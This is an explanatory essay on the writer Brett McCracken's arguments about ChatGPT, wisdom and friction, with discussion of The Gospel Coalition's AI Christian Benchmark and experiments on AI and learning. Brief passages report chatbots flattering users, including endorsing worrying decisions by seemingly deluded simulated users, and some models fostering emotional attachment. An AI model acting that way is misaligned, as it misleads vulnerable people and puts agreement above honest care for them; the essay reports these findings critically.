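# Brett McCracken on ChatGPT and Generative AI

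## McCracken's earlier work and the arrival of ChatGPT

Brett McCracken (born 1982) is an American evangelical writer, editor and film critic. He is a senior editor at The Gospel Coalition (TGC), an organisation that publishes articles, podcasts and books for churches, and he wrote *The Wisdom Pyramid* (2021), which guides Christians in choosing what to read, watch and listen to. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has applied the same concerns to generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or code on request. He argues that such software can supply information but not wisdom, and that people lose something when they use it to do their thinking and writing. In August 2026 he announced that TGC would keep AI out of the writing it publishes, apart from spelling checks and simple fact searches.

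McCracken studied at Wheaton College, a Christian college in Illinois, and earned a master's degree in cinema and media studies at UCLA. His website lists three books before *The Wisdom Pyramid*: *Hipster Christianity* (2010), on churches that try to be cool; *Gray Matters* (2013), on the space between legalism and liberty; and *Uncomfortable* (2017), on the awkwardness of belonging to a church. He still reviews films, and in a 2025 review carried by Rotten Tomatoes, he found *Sinners* insightful about temptation but weak on "indwelling sin".

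McCracken's film criticism is relevant to his later writing about AI. In a 2026 episode of *Silicon Spiritualities*, a podcast from The Gospel Coalition, he told the host, Christopher Watkin, that some critics he studied at UCLA looked almost entirely at the finished film, while others asked who had made it and why. He has always preferred the second approach. So, well before he wrote about AI, he had a reason to care whether a person or a machine had made a work.

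TGC belongs to the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that descends largely from John Calvin. It writes for pastors and ordinary church members, mostly online, and runs group courses that it calls cohorts. It also has an Indian edition and a French-language site, Évangile 21. In a 2025 interview, Crossway's *Are We Scrolling Ourselves to Death?*, McCracken acknowledged that his position is odd, calling himself a "techno-skeptical borderline Luddite" who works for a digital ministry. He said he sometimes wonders whether he is adding to the glut, but he defends the work as missionary. Christians go to places stricken by Ebola because people there are dying, and he thinks they should go online for a similar reason. He added that TGC tries to send its readers back to their churches and families, since nothing on a phone can replace a local church.

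### The Wisdom Pyramid

McCracken begins *The Wisdom Pyramid* by complaining that the world has "more and more information, but less and less wisdom". He calls the result an epistemological crisis, in which people no longer know what they can trust and many end up trusting only themselves. He says the crisis became fully visible in 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, when Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year. He writes that the Covid-19 pandemic then made it worse, because bad projections and contradictory advice spread so quickly that people could find an expert online to defend whatever they already wanted to believe.

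Much of his evidence concerns unhappiness. He once asked forty college students whether they had a smartphone, and all forty raised a hand. When he asked whether the phone had made them better, happier and healthier, three did. He cites the psychologist Jean Twenge, who found that mental-health problems among the young began to climb steeply in the years after the iPhone appeared in 2007, and he says the timing is surely no coincidence. He also cites a 2018 insurer's report that diagnoses of major depression among Americans had risen 33 per cent since 2013.

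Perhaps it isn't, but timing alone can't show that phones are the cause. The figures also show a rise in depression, whereas McCracken's complaint is about a decline in wisdom. By wisdom he means right judgement about how to live, growing out of love and reverence for God, which would be hard to measure. The opening works better as a diagnosis from someone who has the same problem. He admits that the phone on his desk had distracted him "probably a dozen times" while he was writing the chapter.

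McCracken traces the sickness to three habits and gives each a chapter: "Information Gluttony", "Perpetual Novelty" and "'Look Within' Autonomy". Publishers Weekly's review of *The Wisdom Pyramid*, which called the book a "rudimentary guide", described the habits more plainly as consuming too much, too fast, and only what pleases.

For the cure he borrows the Food Pyramid, the chart that the US Department of Agriculture published in 1992 to show how much of each food group belongs in a healthy diet. The broad base stands for what people should consume most and the narrow tip for what they should consume least. From the bottom up, with the glosses McCracken gave in a talk for The Gospel Coalition, the layers are:

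1. The Bible, as God's direct revelation.
2. The church, as God's presence among his people.
3. Nature, as God's creation.
4. Books, which train focused attention and critical thinking.
5. Beauty, meaning art and its connection with worship.
6. The internet and social media, which call for intention and purpose.

In its review, Christianity Today, the American evangelical magazine, compared the scheme to Augustine's teaching that people must put their loves in the right order. McCracken asks people to do the same with what they take in. He seems to rank sources by how lasting and reliable they are and by how directly they come from God. That explains why nature sits below books in the diagram, where it counts for more, even though books contain far more facts.

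The internet sits at the tip of the pyramid, where the old food chart had fats and sweets, because it is the least reliable source and encourages all three bad habits. It offers more than anyone can absorb, its content changes by the hour, and users can pick whatever flatters them. McCracken doesn't ask anyone to give it up, but he treats it like sugar, which is harmful when it makes up most of what people consume.

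The internet complicates the scheme because it is a channel as well as a source. A Bible app, a digitised book and a TGC article all arrive through it, and McCracken told Crossway that he reads the Bible on his phone in church when he forgets his printed copy. His pyramid still works as long as the reader can tell which layer a text came from. A reader who opens Augustine on a tablet knows that he is reading Augustine, but chatbots would make the source harder to identify.

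### What McCracken takes from Neil Postman

Much of this draws on Neil Postman, an American media critic whose *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) attacked television. In McCracken's summary for Crossway, Postman thought the shift from a print culture to a television culture changed how people reasoned and argued, whatever the programmes were about. Television existed to gather an audience for advertisers, and amusement did that better than careful thought, so it crept into everything, including the news.

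McCracken and Ivan Mesa, TGC's editorial director, applied this to smartphones in *Scrolling Ourselves to Death* (2025), a collection of essays they edited. McCracken thinks the incentives have grown stronger since Postman's day because more companies now compete for the same limited attention. He also regards attention as a spiritual matter, because what people attend to shapes what they love and scrolling through a feed takes time away from prayer.

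McCracken also shares Postman's habit of weighing a technology's benefits against its harms. On The Gospel Coalition's podcast, Watkin paraphrased Postman as saying that every new technology gives people something and takes something away. McCracken agreed, and credited the same approach to the earlier media theorist Marshall McLuhan. He wants Christians to avoid both pessimism that ignores a tool's benefits and enthusiasm that misses its harms. He listed relief from dull administrative work as a benefit of AI, and the loss of patience and of practice in thinking as harms.

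Postman's rule of looking for a loss is sensible but limited. Even the printing press and the washing machine took something away, so people still have to judge how large a loss will be and whether the gain outweighs it.

Postman's later book *Technopoly* makes the stronger claim, which McCracken also adopts, that tools people pick up freely tend to become things they cannot live without, until the tools in effect control them. Matt Tully, who interviewed McCracken for Crossway, raised the objection that people also depend on electricity, running water and cars, and hardly anyone thinks this is a problem. McCracken replied that nobody goes into withdrawal when the power goes out. He said that phones and social media are addictive, and that companies hired behavioural psychologists to make them so because longer use brings in more advertising money.

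That reply is strong against social media, but it is less clear how well it applies to a chatbot that someone consults for two minutes to fix a spreadsheet. By 2026 McCracken was connecting AI to addiction himself, telling Watkin that companies profit when users get hooked on AI programs and subscriptions as well as on phones. But his main worries about AI don't depend on addiction. In his view, a person could use ChatGPT without feeling compelled to and still lose the habit of thinking hard.

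### ChatGPT and the first evangelical responses

When ChatGPT was released, it was a web page where users typed a question or instruction and received an answer in fluent prose. It ran on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such a program breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, as Evangelical Focus explained, learns how likely they are to occur in different sequences. When someone asks a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. OpenAI also had people rate sample answers and used the ratings to make the model more likely to give answers people preferred.

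This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, which is why early users encountered invented facts stated confidently. The first version also did not look anything up. It answered from patterns it had learned in training, on text that ran to about 2021. A Baptist Press report of 14 March 2023, published by the Baptist Standard as *AI raises questions about what it means to be human* (2023), incorrectly said that ChatGPT would "scan the internet" for its response.

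ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, according to Évangile 21, and had passed 100 million by January 2023. Christian writers began to respond within weeks, and some were not alarmed. Christianity Today's *Why Educators Shouldn’t Be Worried About AI*, published on 23 December 2022, treated the chatbot as a prompt to recover a fuller idea of education than the production of essays. The experts in the Baptist Press report considered ChatGPT one more step in an existing technology, and nothing to fear in itself.

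The sharpest early argument was about sermons. *AI Might Teach, But It Can’t Preach* (Moore, 2023), published on 26 January, began with Josh Franklin, a New York rabbi who had delivered a sermon written by ChatGPT and then asked his congregation to guess the author. They named Jonathan Sacks, one of the most admired Jewish preachers of recent decades. Russell Moore, then editor in chief of *Christianity Today*, granted that a machine might soon write orthodox, well-argued sermons every week, in the style of any preacher. But he argued that a sermon does more than convey information. In his view, the preacher is an ambassador who brings a message from God, and the congregation needs to hear it from "a fellow redeemed sinner" who has wrestled with the text. Moore compared the congregation to the parents of a missing soldier, who should learn their son's fate from an officer at the door, not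 from a text message.

Moore concedes at the outset that the product is good, so no improvement in the software can refute him. But his comparison with the officer proves less than he needs. Franklin was a human being standing in front of his own congregation, and he still read out a machine's words. If that was wrong, it must be because he hadn't struggled with the text, and Moore says much less about that struggle than about presence.

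Five days later, a preacher and a data scientist, Alison and Jonathan, argued in Christianity Today's *ChatGPT Has No Future in the Pulpit* (2023) that a language model learns only from past writing, so it can recombine what people have already said but cannot imagine anything new. They said that ChatGPT would have preached racism had it existed before the abolition of slavery. They concluded that it could not replace preaching that is prophetic, creative or deeply prayerful. The point about prayer resembles Moore's because it concerns what the preacher does before God. The claim about novelty is much riskier because it depends on the limits of the software, and later developments could disprove it.

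*Christians Are Asking ChatGPT About God. Is This Different From Googling?* (Christianity Today, 26 May 2023) gathered the views of eight Christians who worked with AI or followed it closely. Ang Wie Hay, a preacher and IT practitioner in Singapore, was grateful for faster sermon preparation and hoped pastors would spend the saved hours with God. Marcelo Cabral, of the Brazilian Association of Christians in Science, thought ChatGPT could help with Bible study but feared that automating the work would atrophy "minds and hearts". Sharath Chandra Kogila, who managed AI products at Dell in Bangalore, pointed out that a reader cannot trace a chatbot's statements back to a source as he can with a web page. McCracken's pyramid was not designed for this problem, because it sorts sources into layers, and a chatbot may combine scripture, a commentary and an angry forum post in a single paragraph that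 the reader cannot separate.

Views within TGC's own network were also mixed. In late 2023, the Indian edition of The Gospel Coalition published a guide to using ChatGPT wisely that opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, something TGC's 2026 rules would not allow. The human author immediately disclosed ChatGPT's role and admitted rejecting ten earlier attempts.

This account of McCracken's views draws on *The Wisdom Pyramid*, his 2025 and 2026 interviews, his 2026 article on AI writing and an undated piece for the Bible-software company Logos, but not on any essay he published at TGC in 2023. In the Logos piece, *From Data to Discernment*, he expects AI to pervade daily life as thoroughly as the internet has. He takes it for granted that Christians will use it and thinks they have to work out how.

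When Mesa suggested to Crossway that AI only builds on what humans have already made, McCracken answered that the Beatles and Elvis did the same, and that he could not clearly see how AI's remixing differed from an artist's. At that time he had played with ChatGPT but did not otherwise use it, and he said that something about it "weirds me out". By August 2026, when he wrote about AI and writing for The Gospel Coalition, he was regularly using Claude or ChatGPT in everyday life.

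## Why McCracken says a chatbot cannot be wise

McCracken makes his fullest case in *From Data to Discernment*, his article for Logos. It discusses ChatGPT, so he wrote it after November 2022, and the list of his books at the end leaves out *Scrolling Ourselves to Death*, so he probably wrote it before 2025. His argument has five steps:

1. AI sorts, combines and summarises knowledge very quickly when someone gives it a question or a problem.
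2. Wisdom is something else. It judges which problems matter most, weighs them morally and knows how to live.
3. Wisdom begins in the fear of the Lord (Proverbs 9:10), which means reverence and awe before God, and God gives it to those who ask him (James 1:5).
4. A machine cannot love God, fear him or worship him. People can, because God made them in his image.
5. So a machine cannot be wise, however much it knows.

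McCracken expects that ChatGPT could list ten true things about God if asked. But he thinks a person becomes wise by knowing and loving God, which is different from having correct facts about him. Similarly, he thinks some people with several doctorates are angry and narcissistic and have little wisdom.

### What the definition settles

Some of McCracken's reasons are about ability. He writes that AI is not good at knowing why a problem is a problem, cannot tell greater concerns from lesser ones, and cannot evaluate anything morally. Researchers could test these claims by giving the same hard dilemmas to chatbots and experienced pastors, hiding who wrote which answer, and asking good judges to compare them.

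No such test could affect the claim about worship. If wisdom has to come from love for God, and software cannot love God, then a chatbot that beat every pastor in the comparison would still not be wise. This makes the conclusion very secure, but we can't use it to predict how good a chatbot's advice will be. Someone who doesn't share McCracken's faith also has no reason to accept step 3, and may use "wisdom" to mean good judgement from any source.

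The definition also excludes many people. McCracken accepts some of this, writing that humans who choose not to love cannot be wise. But the definition would also exclude an atheist grandmother whose family rightly trusts her advice. Reformed Christians usually explain such cases by common grace, the kindness God shows to believers and nonbelievers alike. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, a 2025 report on how chatbots answer religious questions, counts technology as common grace. A Christian could therefore take good counsel from the grandmother, and perhaps from a chatbot, without calling either wise in McCracken's full sense.

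McCracken also asked ChatGPT whether artificial intelligence can be wise, and he introduces its reply by remarking that AI seems to agree with him. ChatGPT replied that AI can perform tasks that seem wise but lacks empathy, creativity, moral judgement, consciousness and personal experience. It concluded that AI cannot replace human wisdom. But it also described the missing qualities as "not yet within the reach" of current technology, while McCracken thinks AI will never have them. The reply also did not mention God, on whom McCracken's argument depends.

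The testimony is very weak evidence in any case, because a chatbot's remarks about itself come from its training, like everything else it writes. They reflect what people have written about AI, and what OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to say, more than what ChatGPT is.

The Gospel Coalition's *Can You Rely on AI for Theology?* has two more exchanges of this kind. Keith Plummer, dean of the divinity school at Cairn University, asked a chatbot why it called itself "I" if it had no self. It denied having consciousness, emotions or desires, and said the pronoun made conversation easier. Plummer suspected that someone wanted users to forget they were dealing with an algorithm. He also said that a chatbot isn't sorry when it apologises for a mistake. That may be right, but if we can't take its apology as evidence of regret, we can't take its denial as evidence that it has no self. In the other exchange,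 ChatGPT predicted that AI would develop emotional intelligence and become good at therapy and at caring for the elderly. McCracken probably wouldn't accept ChatGPT's word for that. He puts little weight on his own exchange, though, and his argument would be just as strong without it.

### Emotion, suffering and the body

In the *Silicon Spiritualities* interview, McCracken gave more reasons for step 4. He told Watkin that fear is an emotion and that wisdom depends on emotions such as fear and love. Watkin asked whether he was confident that AI would never feel any. McCracken said he would probably commit to that claim. He expects AI to become very good at acting out emotion and pointed to companion chatbots that already do it. But he compared them to film actors who give a convincing portrayal. He thinks having an emotion requires having a body, because God made people with head, heart and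 soul together.

The comparison explains the distinction well, but it doesn't show which side a machine falls on. An actor playing a widower has a life offstage, and people can ask him about it afterwards, so they know he isn't grieving. Nobody can observe a chatbot offstage, and McCracken has good reason not to rely on what it reports about itself.

McCracken then told The Gospel Coalition's audience that suffering is a kind of school. God taught Job through suffering, and Psalm 90 asks God to teach people to number their days. People learn from their limits and from knowing that they will die. He added that even if a machine developed something like consciousness, it would still lack the finitude of an embodied creature. This concession means he doesn't need to prove that machines are unconscious.

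Watkin acknowledged that a sceptic might call this naive because engineers could build an AI that suffers. He replied that imitating suffering is very different from taking part in the human condition, which brings suffering with it. He granted that an AI might one day seem to love or grieve in a way he could not tell apart from a human's, but he thought the difference would remain.

This answers someone who treats a machine's sad words as suffering, but not the sceptic Watkin described, who supposed that the machine really does suffer. Calling that suffering an imitation assumes what is in dispute. Watkin can still say that the machine would not share in *human* suffering, which is surely true, but that leaves open why only human suffering should teach wisdom.

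McCracken would presumably answer that wisdom requires a body, but this conflicts with his own tradition. Christians have long held that angels worship God without having bodies, and that God was already perfectly wise before he took on flesh in Christ. So a body can't be necessary for every kind of wisdom. It may well be necessary for human wisdom, which people gain by growing old, being ill and losing those they love, and McCracken probably means no more than that. But this would show only that a machine lacks human wisdom. To show that it could have no wisdom at all, he has to go back to step 4 and say that God did not make it for worship. That is a theological belief, and no discovery about bodies or emotions would establish it.

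### New knowledge and the temptation in Eden

In the Logos article, McCracken also makes a claim that has turned out to be false. He writes that AI "does not create new knowledge" and doesn't originate questions or large theories as a theologian, philosopher or poet does.

AI systems have produced new mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., Nature, 2023) describes an early case, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. The system had a language model write programs, scored them automatically and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. It was tested on the cap set problem, which asks how many points someone can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports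 that a later DeepMind system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied twice. According to the paper, this was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

Human discoveries rest on earlier work and still count as new knowledge, so it would not be enough for McCracken to reply that the machines only recombined what people already knew. Both systems did depend on people, who wrote the programs that scored each attempt. McCracken had in any case conceded the general point to both Watkin and Crossway. He also predicted to Watkin that AI's output would get worse if people stopped making original things for it to draw on. That may prove true of painting or songs, but it is less likely in mathematics, where a computer can check a new proof without any human example to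 compare it with.

None of this refutes McCracken's claim about wisdom, because he never derived it from his claim about knowledge. He expected from the start that AI would surpass people in knowledge, if it hadn't already. A mathematician who found a faster way to multiply grids of numbers could still be unwise about whether to forgive a brother or leave a job. People also posed both of these problems, so the two results don't contradict his remark about originating questions. Still, he was wrong about one limit of the software, which is a reason to be wary of his other claims about its limits, such as that it cannot rank concerns or judge morally.

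More knowledge could even increase his worry. He told Watkin that Adam and Eve tried to become like God by going around him, and that AI offers the same temptation. In his view, smartphones already gave people something close to knowing everything, being everywhere and being able to do anything, and AI exaggerates the effect. He recommended the television series *Pluribus*, in which an infection joins almost everyone into one mind, giving each of them access to everything that people know. A few characters are immune and remain ordinary, limited human beings.

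McCracken interprets the sin in the Garden of Eden as bypassing God. He thinks people may pursue knowledge to glorify God, so a Christian mathematician who uses AI to prove a theorem isn't repeating that sin. The comparison between AI and the garden is a warning about the user's motives, which someone using a library could also have.

### Taking a personal question to ChatGPT

McCracken gave Watkin the example of someone in a romantic relationship who wonders whether it is wise to continue, and asks ChatGPT because that is easier than asking a pastor or praying about it. He thinks she would probably do better not to ask it. The example is plausible given a Common Sense Media survey, cited in TGC's feature on AI and theology, in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI as a companion and a third said they would rather discuss serious matters with AI than with real people.

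Suppose a woman has been seeing a man for a year and he wants to marry her. ChatGPT could ask whether they share a faith, how they argue and what each expects about children and money. It could also describe the signs of a controlling partner, and all of this might help her. But ChatGPT would know only what she typed, and people in love leave things out. A good pastor may have seen the man lose his temper at a church lunch. The pastor can ask the question she was hoping to avoid, and can still help her in five years if the marriage goes badly.

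The chatbot may also flatter her. The full report on TGC's benchmark quotes a joint test from the summer of 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models and found that all of them were sometimes too agreeable. Some even endorsed worrying decisions by simulated users who seemed deluded. A woman who has half decided to say yes could easily phrase her question so that the chatbot agrees. These are good reasons to follow McCracken's advice, and an atheist could accept all of them.

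These reasons also depend on the particular pastor and chatbot. A pastor may be careless, may be an old friend of the man's parents, or may never have had a proper conversation with her. She could also ask both, and McCracken mainly objects to the machine replacing the pastor.

McCracken would have to agree that a book can give wise advice without being wise itself. He puts the Bible at the base of his pyramid and other books further up, yet a printed copy of Proverbs doesn't fear the Lord. The obvious explanation is that the book only carries the wisdom of whoever wrote it. If ChatGPT quotes Proverbs accurately, it carries that wisdom in the same way. Gavin Ortlund, a theologian who helped to grade the benchmark, went further and allowed that a chatbot might say something profound that nobody had considered before.

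But most of what a chatbot writes is a new combination of sentences, and no wise person has judged whether it is right for the user. Watkin suggested that such writing may have too much soul, because reading it is like hearing from the whole world at once instead of from one person. The benchmark report makes a harsher complaint, that language models mistake "the common for the true". It gives the example that a model trained on the writing of the early 1600s would have described Galileo as wrong about the solar system.

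Somebody has to judge whether the advice is wise or foolish, and McCracken gives that job to the user when he writes that AI informs and wisdom evaluates. This works well for people who already have good judgement, but James 1:5 addresses the person who lacks wisdom, and she is the least able to tell good advice from bad. The benchmark report notes that she used to have to decide which Google links to trust, and that a chatbot makes this choice for her. For someone like her, McCracken's advice to go to God and to a person who knows her makes a lot of sense.

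### The AI Christian Benchmark

TGC has tried to measure what chatbots tell people about Christianity. Mike Graham, programme director of its Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics, noticed that companies tested their models on law-school and business-school entrance exams. He decided someone should test them on the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share.

He took seven questions that people have often typed into Google: who Jesus is, whether he existed, whether he rose from the dead, what the gospel is, whether God exists, why God allows suffering and how reliable the Bible is.

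Graham's team put them to the free versions of seven popular AI platforms, with no added context, because most people would ask that way. Seven Christian scholars then graded the answers by hand. A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, and 80 or more that it reflected historic Protestant creeds and TGC's own statement of faith. The executive summary, Graham's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2025), gives these overall results:

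| Platform | Score out of 100 | Where its answers led, in Graham's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | Towards Christian faith |
| Perplexity | 64 | Towards Christian faith |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 61 | All sides given roughly equal space |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 59 | All sides given roughly equal space |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 52 | Away from Christian faith |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 50 | Away from Christian faith |
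| Llama 3.7 (Meta) | 40 | Away from Christian faith |

DeepSeek answered that believers regard the resurrection as fact and that many scholars think it highly probable. Llama answered that there was little evidence either way and that belief depended largely on faith.

Even the two leading platforms scored just below Graham's threshold for Nicene Christianity. He told TGC's reporter that DeepSeek had won "by far", but the published scores show it tied with Perplexity. The groupings are also inconsistent. TGC's feature puts Claude among the platforms that presented all sides, while the G20 Interfaith Forum's June slides, *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), list three such platforms and only two that steer people away.

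Graham had expected the platforms to score about the same, since they use similar technology and training text. He blames the differences on alignment, the work companies do to steer a model away from harmful or unwanted answers, and writes that no other theory accounts for them. That claim is too strong, because the models also differ in size and in their mix of training text, and Perplexity searches the web before it answers. He also treats the same opening sentence in many answers as a sign of human interference, but a model that assigns one opening a much higher probability than the rest will keep producing it even if nobody wrote it in. His team could have tested his explanation by varying the alignment of a single model and measuring the change in its score, but they did not.

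The low scores don't show ignorance either, since according to Graham, every platform can get full marks if the user asks for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. His benchmark measures a model's default answers, which matter because a curious unbeliever wouldn't think to mention the creed. He admits that he published quickly and that seven questions are few.

A much larger version followed in October 2026. Its French edition, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), covers 46 models and adds tests of ethics, Bible knowledge and emotional attachment. The Chinese models had lost their lead in theology. AI did very well on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, better than people. Most platforms encouraged users to go to church only when asked, and behaviour that fosters emotional attachment was still a serious problem, especially in OpenAI's GPT models.

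The ethics results are the most relevant to McCracken's argument. The models averaged 2.3 out of 5 when the question had no Christian context, and 3.9 when it did. One question asked whether adultery is wrong if the spouse fully consents, and a second version asked whether it is wrong *in Christianity*. So the models can reproduce a good deal of Christian ethics but often don't unless the question mentions Christianity. McCracken could fairly call this information without wisdom, since a man who loves God doesn't need to be reminded that adultery is wrong. But a well-read secular professor would also answer the two versions differently. The scores measure agreement with Christian teaching, and McCracken would still deny that a model was wise if it gave the Christian answer every time, because it could do so without loving anything.

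Doctrinal questions are also not much like the one facing the woman deciding whether to marry. A study by researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities used questions closer to hers. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the researchers tested 27 models with 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage and addiction, and asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect religion to come up in the answers. A study like that can show whether a chatbot mentions God to a grieving widow. McCracken cares about whether the widow was right to ask a chatbot, and answering that would require following people for years after they took the advice.

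## Which work McCracken would hand to a machine

McCracken is happy to give some work to a chatbot. In his August 2026 article for The Gospel Coalition, he says he and his wife saved hours of searching online by asking Claude to plan which solid foods to introduce to their seven-month-old. He also approves of using AI to code websites and clean up spreadsheets. He distinguishes these jobs from the ones people should keep by looking at what the work does to the person doing it.

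On The Gospel Coalition's podcast, Watkin asked McCracken to imagine Sarah, a 17-year-old at his church who wants to be an illustrator. She discovers that an image generator can make pictures better than hers in seconds, and she asks why she should keep drawing or study art at college. McCracken said he would sympathise, because he has had the same crisis as a writer. Then he would tell her that art is mostly about the process between the first idea and the finished work, and that this process matters first of all for who she is becoming.

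He takes the same view of his own writing. He admits that AI can produce in five seconds something almost as good as, or better than, what takes him days. But when he finished *The Wisdom of Sleep* (2026), he felt he had "already won", whether or not anyone read it, because God had met him while he was writing.

This gives Sarah a good reason to draw, but a weaker one to study art at college, because she will have to earn a living afterwards. An author with a publisher can treat sales as unimportant more easily than she can. McCracken's only answer about money is that artists like her may become more valuable if AI keeps needing original work.

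He also worries that people will become less able to think. He told Watkin that thinking is like a muscle that atrophies without use, and cited Nicholas Carr's book *The Shallows* for the claim that the internet has already begun to weaken it. He fears that eventually nobody will be able to step back and assess things deeply. In the August article he applied this to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, and predicted that both the ability and the appetite to read and write would atrophy.

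These two concerns need different evidence. It would be hard to measure whether drawing makes Sarah a more patient person, but researchers can measure whether people who use AI get worse at thinking without it.

### Friction that forms a person

McCracken judges which tasks to hand to a machine by their friction, meaning the effort, delay or difficulty involved. He told The Gospel Coalition that friction isn't good in itself. He thinks people should remove friction that teaches them nothing, and that doing so is the sort of work God gave Adam and Eve when he told them to bring order to the world. But he thinks people should keep friction if it makes them patient and diligent, or aware of their limits.

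In his Logos article, McCracken says pastors preparing a sermon can use AI to help parse Hebrew and Greek, sort through cross-references and trace a theme across the Bible, but should never hand these jobs over completely. The software saves time and may also find links that a person relying on memory would miss. But he thinks pastors should wrestle with the text themselves, because that is how they take in its truth and work out how it applies to ordinary life.

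McCracken gives students the example of *Crime and Punishment*. A summary might help them remember the plot and themes, but he thinks part of the point of a novel is spending time in its world and feeling what its words evoke. He says the same about the Psalms and Job, which are poetry. On the morning of the podcast, his reading plan had given him three chapters of Numbers, "not the most stimulating reading". He could have got the main points from ChatGPT in thirty seconds, but he thinks he would have lost something good. He says God could have revealed himself in 10,000 bullet points but instead gave people a book full of strange genres.

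The argument about Dostoevsky is stronger than the one about Numbers. Someone who reads only a summary of *Crime and Punishment* hasn't read the novel at all, even if reading it would have done nothing for his character. The same is true of Job. But much of Numbers consists of census lists and regulations, which a summary can convey fairly well. To defend reading those parts in full, McCracken has to rely on the patience that reading them builds, or on his belief that God speaks through the whole text.

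McCracken would let AI read legal small print, such as a 90-page document or the terms and conditions of a subscription. This is his easiest case, because hardly anyone reads terms and conditions now, so nobody would lose practice at reading them. He would also allow it in sound engineering, since he accepts using AI to carry out ideas, though not to come up with them. People in the music industry told him that AI already helps them mix and edit songs and cuts their costs.

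He doesn't entirely trust that line, though. He said artists who start using AI in small ways will probably go on to use it in bigger ones. If he is right, each use the test permits makes a forbidden one more likely. He offered no evidence for his prediction, and he didn't say how an artist might keep to the small uses.

### The comparison with printing

Watkin objected that someone in the sixteenth century could have complained that the printing press made books too easy to produce and deprived people of the precious labour of copying them by hand. He asked McCracken whether today's complaints about AI are any different.

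McCracken replied that they are not very different. He agreed that copying manuscripts must have formed the copyists spiritually, and pointed out that some teachers still make students copy texts by hand because it helps them remember. So printing destroyed something valuable, but he said it also brought a new kind of friction, since many more people now had to sit alone with a book and make sense of it, which is hard, especially with the Bible.

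McCracken answers honestly, but he concedes a lot. If the world was right to accept printing, then losing some formative labour can't be enough to condemn a technology. We would also need to know what new friction AI brings, and McCracken didn't name any. Checking a chatbot's claims or learning to ask it good questions might count.

He could have made the stronger reply that the printing press took over the copying but left the thinking to writers and readers. A chatbot can write the book and then summarise it, so neither the writer nor the reader has to think about it.

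Watkin added a comparison he remembered from the writer John Dyer. For most of history people struggled to get enough calories, but in recent decades many have had to avoid eating too many. People have likewise spent centuries removing friction from their lives, and now they may have to decide how much to keep. This seems right, but nobody can tell from it how much friction is healthy.

### Experiments on AI and learning

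*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI weakens thinking. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023. Over four ninety-minute sessions, one group practised mathematics with textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints but not answers.

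The American broadcaster KQED reported that students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a test they took alone. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

This fits McCracken's test well. The harm appeared when the software removed the effort, and largely disappeared when it left some effort in place. But the hints didn't help the students learn more, even though they did far better in practice. The students were also still learning the topics, so the experiment shows that some of them failed to build a skill, rather than that an existing skill atrophied like a muscle.

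*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, studied essay writing, which is closer to McCracken's own work. The researchers asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Activity in different parts of the brain was least connected in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just produced, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

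The striking quotation result supports McCracken's view that people take in what they labour over. The brain recordings are weaker evidence, because people probably think less hard while using a tool, and that isn't damage. The study can't establish a lasting decline, since only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without it and those who had used no tools tried it.

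The strongest experiments from 2026 are by Liu, Christian and colleagues, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised trials. Some people worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. People could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

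| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by those who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by those who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. In the second trial, everyone took a short test first, without help, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough in that trial to be due to chance.

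How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI. The participants chose how to use it, so some other difference between them may explain the gap, although they had done about equally well on the first test.

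Each session lasted about fifteen minutes, which is too short for anyone's mind to atrophy. Some participants may have been annoyed to lose their helper, and participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. A newer model would probably not have changed the results much, because the researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions.

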